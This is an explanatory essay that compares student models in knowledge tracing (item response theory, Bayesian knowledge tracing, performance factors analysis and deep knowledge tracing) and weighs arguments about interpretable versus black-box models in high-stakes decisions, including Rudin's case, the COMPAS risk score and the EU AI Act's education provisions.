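# Interpretability versus accuracy in high-stakes prediction, and the missing ability estimate in deep knowledge tracing

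## Student models and what they estimate

Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting a student's next answers from their past answers. Tutoring software uses the predictions to choose the next exercise and to decide when a student has practised enough. The older models are small statistical models that are built on explicit assumptions about how learning works and include a number for how much the student knows. In 2015 a group from Stanford University, Khan Academy and Google instead tried a recurrent neural network, a general-purpose model for sequences. They called it deep knowledge tracing, or DKT, and reported a large gain in accuracy.

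Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) outputs only predicted answers. Critics consider this a serious fault because it gives teachers and students no estimate of ability, and because they think decisions about someone's schooling should not rest on a model that nobody can interpret. Similar arguments arise in medicine, criminal justice and credit, where opaque models compete with interpretable ones. Judging the criticism of DKT requires some familiarity with the older student models, because "ability" means something a little different in each, and it is debatable whether the word fits one of them at all.

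### The prediction task

A tutoring program logs each question a student answers and whether the answer was right, as in "question 7, right; question 7, wrong; question 12, right". Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, define a knowledge tracing model as any function that takes such a sequence and returns the probability of a right answer for every question the student could meet next. If the system has 50 questions, the model returns 50 probabilities, which the program recomputes after each answer.

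The tag on a question may name the exact exercise (3 + 4) or the skill the exercise requires (single-digit addition). This example comes from *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016). A skill here is a unit of knowledge that someone, usually a subject expert, has attached to a set of questions. Much of the literature calls this a "knowledge component".

Errors in the output matter less when the program is choosing the next exercise than when it is deciding whether to stop practice on a skill. If a designer wants exercises that are hard but within reach, the program can pick one with a predicted success of about 0.7 rather than 0.98 or 0.15, and a poor choice wastes a few minutes. Tutors of this kind work towards mastery, the point at which the program counts a skill as known and lets the student move on. A student who is moved on too early lacks the skill, while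 one who is kept too long drills something already learned.

An early trial illustrates how much the stopping rule can affect the number of exercises a student does. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) followed 25 students through a short course in the programming language Lisp. After 40 required exercises, the tutor kept assigning remedial ones until its estimate for every programming rule reached 0.95. Students did an average of 23 extra exercises, ranging from 1 to 49 depending on the tutor's estimates. By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 schools in 14 US states were teaching mathematics with tutors built on the same technology, according to *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000).

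Any function that turns histories into probabilities meets the definition of the task, which doesn't mention ability. Khalid and colleagues call a model "interpretable" only if it also gives an explicit ability estimate for each student on each skill at each moment. Other writers use the word more broadly, for a model whose parameters and steps a person can read as statements about learning. A model can meet the first definition but not the second, since an engineer can design a network to output a number called ability without making its inner workings any clearer.

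### Item response theory

Test designers have used item response theory (IRT) since the 1950s to turn a set of right and wrong answers into a measure of the person who gave them. The simplest version gives each student one number, the ability θ, and each question one number, the difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a right answer, P, depends only on the difference between the student's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b. When the two are equal, P is 0.5. A student with θ = 0.5 has a 0.38 chance of answering a question with b = 1 correctly. If the student's ability rises to 1.5, the chance on the same question becomes 0.62. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 on any question.

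To estimate a student's ability, one finds the θ that makes the observed answers most likely under the formula. Suppose a student answers two questions, with difficulties 0 and 1, and gets one right. The best-fitting θ is 0.5, because a student at that level has chances of 0.62 and 0.38 of answering them correctly, so the expected number of right answers is one, the same as the observed number.

The ability estimate, θ, depends less on which questions are on the test than a raw score does. If the same student answers twenty harder questions, the percentage right will fall, but θ should stay roughly the same because the model accounts for the questions' difficulty. Of these models, this one separates ability from performance most clearly.

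Yeung (2019) points out in *Deep-IRT* that IRT comes from testing and assumes a student's ability stays fixed while they answer. That assumption is reasonable for an hour's exam, but it is a weakness in tutoring, where the software is trying to improve the student's ability. A student who fails ten questions and then passes ten equally hard ones gets the same θ as one who does the reverse, though a teacher would see the first as learning and the second as getting worse.

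### Bayesian knowledge tracing

*Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994) presents Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which accounts for learning. BKT treats each skill separately, as either known or not known. The skills in the original tutors were very small. One algebra skill, for example, was dividing both sides of aX = b by a to solve for X.

Four probabilities describe a skill:

- start: the student already knows it before the first exercise
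- learn: a student who does not know it picks it up at a given exercise
- guess: a student who does not know it answers correctly anyway
- slip: a student who knows it makes a mistake

Researchers fit these numbers in advance to the records of earlier students. The basic model assumes that students don't forget, so a skill can change from unknown to known but not back.

While a new student works, the tutor keeps a running probability that the student knows the skill. Call it L. Each answer triggers an update in two stages. The first is ordinary Bayesian reasoning about the evidence, and gives an intermediate value q:

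after a right answer, q = L(1 − slip) / [L(1 − slip) + (1 − L)·guess]

after a wrong answer, q = L·slip / [L·slip + (1 − L)(1 − guess)]

The second stage adds the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

new L = q + (1 − q)·learn

Suppose a student answers the first exercise correctly on a skill with start 0.3, learn 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1. The student either knew the skill and did not slip (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) or did not know it and guessed (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The probability that the student knew the skill is therefore 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The 0.1 chance of learning the skill after the exercise adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which raises the estimate to about 0.69.

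The same student then gets the second exercise wrong. This answer alone lowers the estimate to about 0.22, and the allowance for learning raises it to about 0.30, almost exactly where it began. Order matters in this model. A wrong answer followed by a right one would have left the estimate at 0.49, because the later answer is better evidence of the student's present state.

The 0.69 is the probability that the student knows the rule, not the share of the rule the student has learned, because BKT treats each skill as either known or unknown. The tutors described by Corbett and colleagues showed this probability on the screen as a bar for each skill, and added a tick once it reached the mastery threshold, which was again 0.95.

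BKT also predicts answers, but with a separate formula:

P(right) = L(1 − slip) + (1 − L)·guess

For the student above, the two numbers run as follows.

| Point in the exercises | Probability that the student knows the skill | Predicted chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| After one right answer | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| After a right answer, then a wrong one | 0.30 | 0.41 |
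| After three right answers in a row | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The near agreement between the columns in the second row is a coincidence of the parameter values. Even a student who certainly knows this skill will slip one time in ten, so predicted success can never rise above 0.90. A tutor that waits for 0.95 in the right-hand column will therefore never stop, while one that waits for 0.95 in the middle column will stop after three correct answers in a row.

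The gap widens when questions are easy to guess. On a true-or-false exercise with a guess probability of 0.5 and the same slip probability, a predicted success of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.46 that the student knows the skill. Two students can therefore have identical predicted scores but quite different estimates of what they know. Corbett and Anderson made clear in 1992 that the purpose of the procedure was to infer the student's knowledge and so guide practice. They used the predicted answers to check that inference.

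BKT's parameters can be read as claims about learning, but that doesn't make the claims true, and people can disagree with them. Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, doubted that understanding is ever binary and that exercises match neatly to single skills. Yeung objects that the basic model treats all students alike, and all questions on a skill alike. The classroom tutors partly addressed this by adjusting the four parameters for each student, using weights computed from the student's errors so far.

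BKT lacks a different ability estimate, one of the student's overall ability. It models each skill separately, so strong work on fractions doesn't change its estimate for decimals. Khajah and colleagues checked whether this loses useful information, using data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. They found a correlation of 0.39 between students' accuracy on the skills they had studied so far and their accuracy on the next one. Some students are better across skills in general, and basic BKT has no way to represent that.

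### Performance factors analysis

Pavlik, Cen and Koedinger (2009), in *Performance factors analysis*, proposed an alternative to BKT that can deal with questions needing several skills at once. It belongs to the same family as IRT and uses the same S-shaped curve. Its immediate ancestor, learning factors analysis, had a fixed ability for each student plus a term that grew with the number of attempts. Performance factors analysis (PFA) splits the attempts into successes and failures and, in the form that Yeung gives, drops the fixed ability altogether:

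P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the sum, over the skills the question needs, of β + γ·(past successes) + ρ·(past failures)

Each skill has its own β, γ and ρ, and all students share them. What differs between students is the two counts.

*Knowledge Inference*, a set of course slides from the University of Pennsylvania, works through an example with β = −0.5, γ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. A new student has z = −0.5 and a predicted probability of success of 0.38. One wrong answer raises z to −0.4 and the prediction to 0.40. A second wrong answer raises them to −0.3 and 0.43, and a right answer then raises them to −0.1 and 0.48. Unlike BKT, the model ignores the order of answers, so two failures and a success give the same result in any sequence.

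Researchers differ on which part of this expression is the ability. Khalid and colleagues use the whole expression for a skill, β + γ·successes + ρ·failures, with β as the level at which everyone starts, so the student in the example has an ability of −0.1. Yeung treats β, with its sign reversed, as the difficulty of the skill and counts only the part that comes from the student's record as ability. This gives an ability of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.5, which has the same form as IRT. The prediction is 0.48 under both readings, so the data can't be used to choose between them.

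The Pennsylvania slides are more sceptical. They describe PFA as measuring latent skill while expressing it only as the probability of a correct answer the next time the skill comes up. There is something to this. For a question that needs a single skill, each value of z corresponds to exactly one value of P, so −0.1 and 0.48 are the same information on two scales. BKT has guessing and slipping standing between knowledge and performance, and IRT has the difficulty of the particular question. In this version of PFA nothing stands between them. (Pavlik's proposals also include versions in which β belongs to the individual question, and there the distance from IRT shrinks.)

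The slopes are also hard to interpret. In the worked example, a wrong answer raised the student's predicted success from 0.38 to 0.40. BKT would treat a wrong answer as evidence that the student doesn't know the skill and, separately, as a chance to learn it. PFA combines both effects in one number, ρ. If ρ is positive, the learning effect outweighs the evidence of not knowing. If ρ is negative, predicted success drops after a failure, which a careless reader could take to mean that mistakes make students worse.

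Rachatasumrit, Carvalho and Koedinger (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how far this confusion goes. They generated artificial students who learned at the same rate from successes and failures but differed in how strong they were on particular skills. Where those differences were large, PFA fitted the data better than a model with a single slope for all attempts, even though the single slope correctly described how the students learned. PFA's two slopes reflected differences between students, so a teacher would have been wrong to read them as two rates of learning. The researchers then added a term for each student's past success rate on a skill, which separated the two effects. One or other of the amended models fitted best on 22 of 27 sets of real student data.

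PFA has a number for each student and skill, which changes as the student works. Khalid and colleagues consider the model interpretable for that reason, which seems fair. But the number is closer to a predicted score than its name implies.

### Deep knowledge tracing

DKT starts from the same log of questions and marks but includes no account of learning. The steps below follow the simple version in Piech and colleagues' paper.

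The network takes numbers as input, so each pair of question and mark is turned into a list of zeros with a single 1, called a one-hot encoding. If there are M questions, the list has 2M places, one for a right answer to each question and one for a wrong answer. With three questions, a right answer to question 2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and a wrong answer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). These lists would be unwieldy for very large sets of questions, so in those cases Piech and colleagues replaced each list with a shorter one of random numbers that serves as a label.

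Next the network updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarises everything so far. In the paper it had 200 entries. The new hidden state h depends on the latest input x and on the previous hidden state:

h(t) = tanh(W₁x(t) + W₂h(t−1) + b₁)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ is a list of constants, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. Because h(t−1) was computed from h(t−2), and so on, an answer from forty exercises ago can still affect the present state. Piech and colleagues also used a more elaborate design, the long short-term memory network, whose units keep a value until something in the input clears it.

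From the hidden state the network computes its output:

y(t) = σ(W₃h(t) + b₂)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in IRT, and y(t) is a list of M probabilities, one for each question. If the student's next question is number 12, the prediction is the twelfth entry.

Training adjusts all the weights so that these predictions fit the students' actual answers. Suppose the twelfth entry is 0.7 and the student answers question 12 next. The penalty is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the answer is right, and −ln 0.3, about 1.20, if it is wrong. The other M − 1 entries incur no penalty at that step, because nobody knows how the student would have answered those questions. Training adds up the penalties over all students and all steps and nudges the weights to reduce the total.

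Khajah and colleagues count roughly 250,000 adjustable weights in a DKT network with 200 memory units and 50 skills. BKT needs 200 for the same skills, four per skill. The network can use any regularity in the data, including the order of exercises, the similarity between skills, and the fact that some students are strong at everything. Nobody has to specify these in advance, which is a large part of the model's appeal. DKT is still a standard point of comparison. For example, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside newer specialised models and general-purpose language models in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*.

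The only term in the equations that could be an ability estimate is the hidden state h. The input x records what the student did. The weights and constants are the same for every student once training ends, so they cannot describe any one student. The output y is about the student, but it consists of predicted answers.

The equations define h only as a summary of the past that helps predict the student's next answer, although Piech and colleagues call it a representation of the student's latent knowledge. Such a summary can include things other than knowledge. Khajah and colleagues give the example of a distracted student. Someone who did badly on the last exercise through inattention will probably do badly on the next one too, so a network that keeps track of recent slumps predicts better. Its hidden state would then mix the slump with what the student knows.

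The individual entries of h have no fixed meaning either. Suppose we reverse the sign of a hidden unit's starting value, its constant, and every weight that connects it to anything else. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the unit's value changes sign at every step, but the predictions stay the same. Two networks can therefore agree about every student and every question, while unit 17 rises with learning in one and falls in the other. Nothing in training favors either network. IRT has some of this freedom too, since adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions. But in IRT the order of the students stays the same, because a higher θ always means a better chance on any given question.

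The hidden state in deep knowledge tracing very likely contains some information about ability, given how well the predictions work. But Khalid and colleagues point out that it has no intuitive interpretation and that there is no immediate way to read an ability off it. Khajah and colleagues note that the network has no part designed for inferring ability, or for learning or forgetting.

In the original DKT experiments, Piech and colleagues tested the model on real students and on students simulated with item response theory. Each simulated student had a true ability level for each concept, which rose with practice and determined the chance of a right answer. DKT received only the answers, without labels showing which concept each exercise belonged to. It predicted new answers as well as a reference model that was given the simulation's true parameters and had to estimate only the students'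 ability, even though DKT had no variable representing ability.

A tutor that runs on DKT therefore has only predicted answers to work with, which is workable for choosing exercises. Khalid and colleagues feed the network an imaginary right answer and an imaginary wrong answer to a candidate exercise, see how the predictions for all exercises shift, and weight the two results by how likely each answer is. If the network gives a student a 0.6 chance on an exercise, and a right answer would raise the summed predictions by 0.30 while a wrong one would lower them by 0.05, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16. The tutor assigns the exercise with the largest gain. Piech and colleagues had a similar procedure in mind, and also suggested that formal testing would become unnecessary if a student's ability were continuously assessed.

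Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) predicts a student's performance on each of M questions but does not estimate ability separately. The average of those predictions depends on which questions are in the system. Adding twenty hard questions would lower every student's average, even if no one had forgotten anything. In item response theory (IRT), the new questions' difficulty parameters would account for the change, and in Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the estimates for the old skills would stay the same. DKT has no separate parameters for difficulty, guessing or slips, so its predictions combine their effects with the student's knowledge.

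### AUC and specificity

Researchers compare these models mainly by how well they predict, and the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose a model makes six predictions. Four of the answers turn out right, and for these it had predicted 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Two turn out wrong, and for these it had predicted 0.65 and 0.3. There are eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In seven of them the right answer has the higher prediction; the exception is 0.6 against 0.65. The AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. (A tie would count as half.)

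Specificity is the share of wrong answers that the model predicted would be wrong, using a cut-off such as 0.5. In the example, the model gave the two wrong answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.65 of being correct. Only the first is below the cut-off, so the specificity is one half. In a tutor, low specificity means that the software often predicts success for students who are about to fail.

If the 0.3 in the example is changed to 0.55, the predictions stay in the same order, so the AUC remains 0.875. But every prediction is now above the cut-off, so the model predicts six right answers out of six and its specificity is zero. AUC depends only on ranking, so it does not measure the actual level of the prediction, which a tutor that stops at a fixed threshold relies on.

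Plain accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, has a different weakness. Students in tutoring systems mostly answer correctly, so a model can be fairly accurate without distinguishing between students. In the test data of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from an online learning platform, 66.5% of the answers were right. A rule that always predicts a right answer is therefore 66.5% accurate on that data, but its specificity is zero and its AUC is 0.5.

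Pelánek (2015), in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*, compared two models of students learning geography. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.792 and 0.784, but at any given cut-off they correctly identified noticeably different shares of the right and wrong answers. Pelánek advised researchers to use AUC more critically and to consider what the model is for. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, still describe AUC and accuracy as the predominant measures, and object that such overall scores don't show where a model's errors come from.

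Both measures use only the model's predictions and the students' answers. If the mastery estimates were deleted from a BKT tutor's records but its predicted answers were kept, its AUC would not change.

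## Arguments for and against requiring an explicit model

Lacking an ability estimate doesn't lower a model's AUC, so critics of DKT have had to object on other grounds. In 2016 they were mostly concerned with what psychologists can learn from a model, but by 2025 the concern was what schools need to make decisions about students.

### How the complaint developed

Piech and colleagues considered their networks interpretable. In their abstract they wrote that the networks outperform earlier models "while allowing straightforward interpretation and discovery of structure in the curriculum". The words "structure in the curriculum" suggest they meant that a curriculum designer could use a trained network to find out which exercises bear on which others. They did not promise in the abstract that a teacher could use it to find out how good one student is at fractions.

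Khajah and colleagues replied a year later that DKT's advantages "come at a price: interpretability". They wrote that Piech's group had avoided analysing the subject beforehand, but then needed a good deal of effort to understand what the network had learned. Khajah and colleagues preferred an extended version of BKT, whose parameters, such as a forgetting rate, have a psychological meaning. When their model groups exercises into skills, it produces a list that anyone can read. A similar list would be difficult to extract from DKT and would only approximate what is in the network.

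This complaint, from researchers interested in how people learn, was about explanatory power. They did not discuss students harmed by opaque decisions. They praised DKT for having no part designed for inferring ability, though this is the remark that sounds most like the later complaint. It comes from a passage on the model's elegance, and they credited the model's generality with making it work on varied data with little preparation.

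Khalid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, because teaching decisions matter so much, knowledge tracing models are typically expected to contain an explicit model of human learning and to give explicit ability estimates. They cite Khajah and colleagues as having criticised deep models for failing to provide such estimates, which overstates that group's criticism. Khalid and colleagues' formal definition of "interpretable" then leaves out the model of learning and keeps only the ability estimates.

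An advantage of this definition is that anyone can check whether a model meets it. But it classifies some models oddly. It excludes basic IRT, because that model gives each student a single fixed ability, yet it accepts a neural network with an extra output labelled "ability".

### Four demands

Critics of DKT ask for at least four things: parameters a person can read, a stated theory of learning, an ability estimate a teacher can act on, and grounds for a student to contest a decision. BKT with published parameters provides all four, which may be why people tend to treat them as one demand. Other models provide only some of them.

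| Model | Readable parameters | Theory of learning | Ability estimate | Student can check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT with published parameters | yes | yes | one per skill | yes |
| BKT with secret parameters | only for the company | yes | one per skill | no |
| Basic IRT | yes | no | one overall | yes, with some statistics |
| A "three right in a row" rule | yes | no | no | yes |
| DKT | no | no | no | only the log of answers |
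| DKT with an added ability output | no | no | yes | only the log of answers |

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar case of secret parameters in COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its documentation indicates that people could understand the formula, but the company treats it as a trade secret, so defendants can't check their scores.

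A student can challenge a tutor's decision without an explicit model of ability. If a tutor moves students on after three right answers in a row, a student who is held back can count the answers and complain if the count is wrong, even though the rule involves no ability estimate or theory of learning. A student who sees only "ability: 0.62" has no idea how to dispute it. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar distinction, arguing that people need the reasoning behind a decision in order to challenge it and that giving them information is not enough.

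Even a readable model does not always give good reasons. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether the student used a hint and then, on both branches, predicts failure if the last answer was wrong. For a student who used a hint and got the last answer wrong, the path through the tree is "used a hint, and last answer wrong". The student might spend a long time arguing about the hint, even though it made no difference to the prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that this is a general problem, because explanations read off such models may be full of conditions that don't matter, even when they are correct.

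A student can still contest the data given to DKT. If the log records a right answer as wrong, the school can correct it and run the network again. But nobody can point to a step in the calculation and say that it treats the student unreasonably.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Rudin mainly objects to training a black-box model and then fitting a second model to explain it.

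1. When a decision can do someone serious harm, the people involved need to know how the model actually reached its output.
2. An explanation added after training cannot fully match what the model computes.
3. An interpretable model of about the same accuracy often exists.
4. In those cases, people should use the interpretable model instead of explaining the black box.

People often have information that a model lacks, which is one reason to want to know how the model works. COMPAS, for example, does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

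A teacher may know that a parent helped with last night's homework. With BKT, the teacher can raise the guess probability for those exercises from 0.2 to 0.6. In the example used earlier, one right answer then raises the probability that the student knows the skill from 0.30 to 0.45 rather than 0.69. DKT has no guess probability to adjust. The teacher could delete the homework from the log, but that would discard the evidence.

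Rudin also worries about data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% for 130 entries with independent errors). This matters less in tutoring, where the software records the answers itself.

How far the argument applies to education depends on whether tutoring decisions are high-stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial by Rudin and David Carlson, describes high-stakes decisions as ones where even a single false positive or false negative could be too many. Most tutoring decisions are far less serious, since a student who moves on too early can usually go back. But the same predictions would be high-stakes if a school used them to award grades or to decide who takes advanced mathematics, or if a DKT network replaced formal tests, as Piech and colleagues suggested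 it might.

Some argue that an explanation can't be fully faithful to a black box, because one that matched it perfectly would compute the same thing and make the black box unnecessary. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, so people can't trust any of the explanations.

That last step doesn't seem to follow, because one can check in each case whether the two models give the same output. The more serious problem is that they can reach the same output in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model can use race to approximate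 a formula that doesn't use it.

I think Rudin's phrase "Explanations must be wrong" is too strong, though.

This argument applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true, such as "if the last answer had been right instead of wrong, the predicted chance on the next question would have been 0.71 instead of 0.58". Anyone with the network can verify that by running it once with each answer. The statement leaves a great deal out, and Rudin doubts that such counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions. *No silver bullet* recommends computing rigorous explanations for both interpretable and opaque models.

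Rudin calls it a myth that one must always give up some accuracy to get an interpretable model. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and counts of past offences, rather than the pixels of an image. Rudin gives the example of a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more accuracy by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them, and its most accurate models were simple.

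*The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. Rudin's earlier, more careful paper says that such applications may exist, but that Rudin has not met one in years of work on health, justice, energy and credit. That experience is broad, but Rudin specialises in building interpretable models, and other teams may not do as well.

Student records look like a favourable case for an explicit model. Khajah and colleagues argue that the inputs and outputs of knowledge tracing already have psychological meaning, so learning features from the data is less necessary than it is with images or speech. However, much of that meaning comes from the skill tags, which someone has to write.

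### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. It depends on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models whose accuracy on a given data set is within a chosen margin of the best. In symbols, for a class of models F, a measure of error L and a margin ε, it is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε }

If the best student model has an AUC of 0.80 and we choose a margin of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with an AUC of at least 0.79. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

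Rudin argues that limited data isn't enough to identify one best model. Many models perform almost equally well but make different predictions. If the set of these models is large and varied enough, some of them probably lie near a simple function, which will then be accurate enough to belong to the set too. Rudin hedges this argument with "I suspect", "probably" and "if this theory holds". Her evidence is that quite different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

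A large Rashomon set does not prove that an interpretable model exists. As the previous section explained, reversing the signs around a hidden unit in DKT leaves every prediction unchanged. A network with 200 such units therefore has 2²⁰⁰ versions, all equally accurate and unreadable. Rudin's argument covers only models that predict differently, which excludes these versions. But a thousand networks can disagree about individual students without any of them being close to a simple model.

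The size of the margin also matters. In the example above, a margin of 0.30 would let a model that guesses at random into the set. Finding an interpretable model in the set is useful only if the margin is too small to matter to the people affected. Rudin concedes that such a model may be hard to find even where one exists. The convincing way to show that one exists is to build it, as Khajah and colleagues tried to do by extending BKT.

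The Rashomon set also makes it difficult to treat a model's parameters as facts. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), with the example of choosing five variables out of 30 for a linear regression, which can be done in over 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well, and each gives a different account of which variables matter.

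Likewise, BKT and PFA might predict equally well, yet a student could pass under one and be assigned more practice under the other. Choosing the more readable model gives the teacher an accurate account of how that model works, but not necessarily of the student. PFA, for example, produced misleading slopes for simulated students.

### Replies from accuracy and from medicine

Breiman drew a conclusion nearly opposite to Rudin's. He thought statisticians should judge a model first by how well it predicts new data. If a readable model predicts poorly, its account of the underlying process deserves less trust, however clear it is. Researchers can start with the accurate model and then look for ways to extract information from it.

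Suppose BKT gives a 0.96 probability that a student knows subtraction, while DKT, which has the better record on such students, predicts that the student will get the next three subtraction questions wrong. A teacher would be unwise to trust BKT's estimate over DKT's prediction just because the estimate has a clearer meaning. DKT also provides a test of BKT's assumptions, since, as Khajah and colleagues point out, the only way to find out whether those assumptions are right is to build a model with different ones and see whether it predicts better.

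Rudin accepts the use of black boxes as benchmarks during development, so both sides would fit an opaque model and an interpretable one. They disagree when the opaque model is slightly more accurate, and the choice should then depend on the size of the gap and how much harm errors would cause. Breiman's argument has little force when the two models are equally accurate. It is also weaker in tutoring than in a field like weather forecasting, because a tutor needs to know what the student has learned, and the log records only answers.

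The philosopher Alex John London replied with examples from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because there was evidence that they worked. London argues that we should likewise ask for careful validation of medical AI, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of accurate diagnoses. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a stronger version of this argument from Watson and colleagues, that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

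*Stop comparing spells* describes a choice between two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest. One uses five well-understood measurements and catches 75% of imminent arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and catches 85%. The article argues, in part, that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two this year.

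Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, use a similar comparison to argue for interpretability. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and gives no explanations, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time but can explain every decision. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. They may be right, but the doctor makes 150 errors per 1,000 patients and the tool makes 20, so the example seems to me a better argument for the tool.

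Philosophers have generalised London's position. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, draw on computational reliabilism, which holds that people can be justified in trusting an algorithm that yields correct results most of the time, whether or not they understand how it works. Doboszewski and Elder add that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. They see little need for interpretable methods where such checks exist.

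London's argument supports DKT only to the extent that there is evidence comparable to a drug trial, which is a demanding condition. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, whereas AUC measures how well a model predicts the next answer in the tutor's own log. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would randomly assign students to tutors running on different models and give everyone the same post-test. The argument also does little for students who want to contest a decision, and they usually can't refuse a remedial unit the way a patient can usually refuse lithium.

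### The cost of an explicit model

Interpretable models take more work. Someone with knowledge of the field has to decide what counts as interpretable there, and finding the best simple model can be a computationally hard problem. Rudin acknowledges these difficulties but argues that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

To improve BKT, Khajah and colleagues had to work out what the basic model was missing and devise a separate remedy for each gap, and the version that discovers skills needs heavy computation. DKT required no such analysis. A company with one mathematics course and millions of students probably has the resources for the extra work, but a small publisher with forty courses might reasonably decide that it doesn't, especially if the software only chooses exercises.

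Researchers at Khan Academy have gone further and described the missing ability parameter as a benefit. In *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*, Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues point out that they had to retrain their IRT model before it could use a student's new answers, whereas DKT updates its predictions after every answer without retraining. This matters on a large platform, since they found IRT so slow to train that they ran the comparison with IRT on a tenth of the eligible students.

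But the delay comes from the way they fitted IRT, and a model can have an ability estimate without it. BKT updates its estimate after each answer with two lines of arithmetic. So does the Elo system, which comes from chess and which Khalid and colleagues used to simulate students:

new θ = θ + κ(x − P)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, P is the predicted chance of a right answer, and κ sets the size of the step. A student with θ = 0.5 has a 0.38 chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. If κ is 0.4 and the student gets it right, θ rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.62, or about 0.75. A platform can therefore update immediately and still have ability estimates, though Khalid and colleagues warn that Elo's parameters are difficult to estimate from data.

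### Legal duties in the European Union

Rudin proposed two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A company selling a DKT tutor could meet the milder rule by fitting BKT to its own data and publishing the accuracy of both models.

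The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains neither rule. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, among them systems for evaluating learning outcomes, including those whose results steer a person's learning. That is a fair description of a knowledge tracing tutor in a school. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the system transparent enough for the school to interpret its output. The Act does not require an ability estimate. A predicted 0.7 chance of a right answer is arguably easy enough to interpret, even if the network behind it is not.

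These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that these uses include education. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

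Article 86 of the Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation. According to SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the right covers decisions that are based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Whoever used the system, such as a school, must provide the explanation. A student probably could not use this right to question the choice of the next exercise, but might be able to use it if refused a place on a course.

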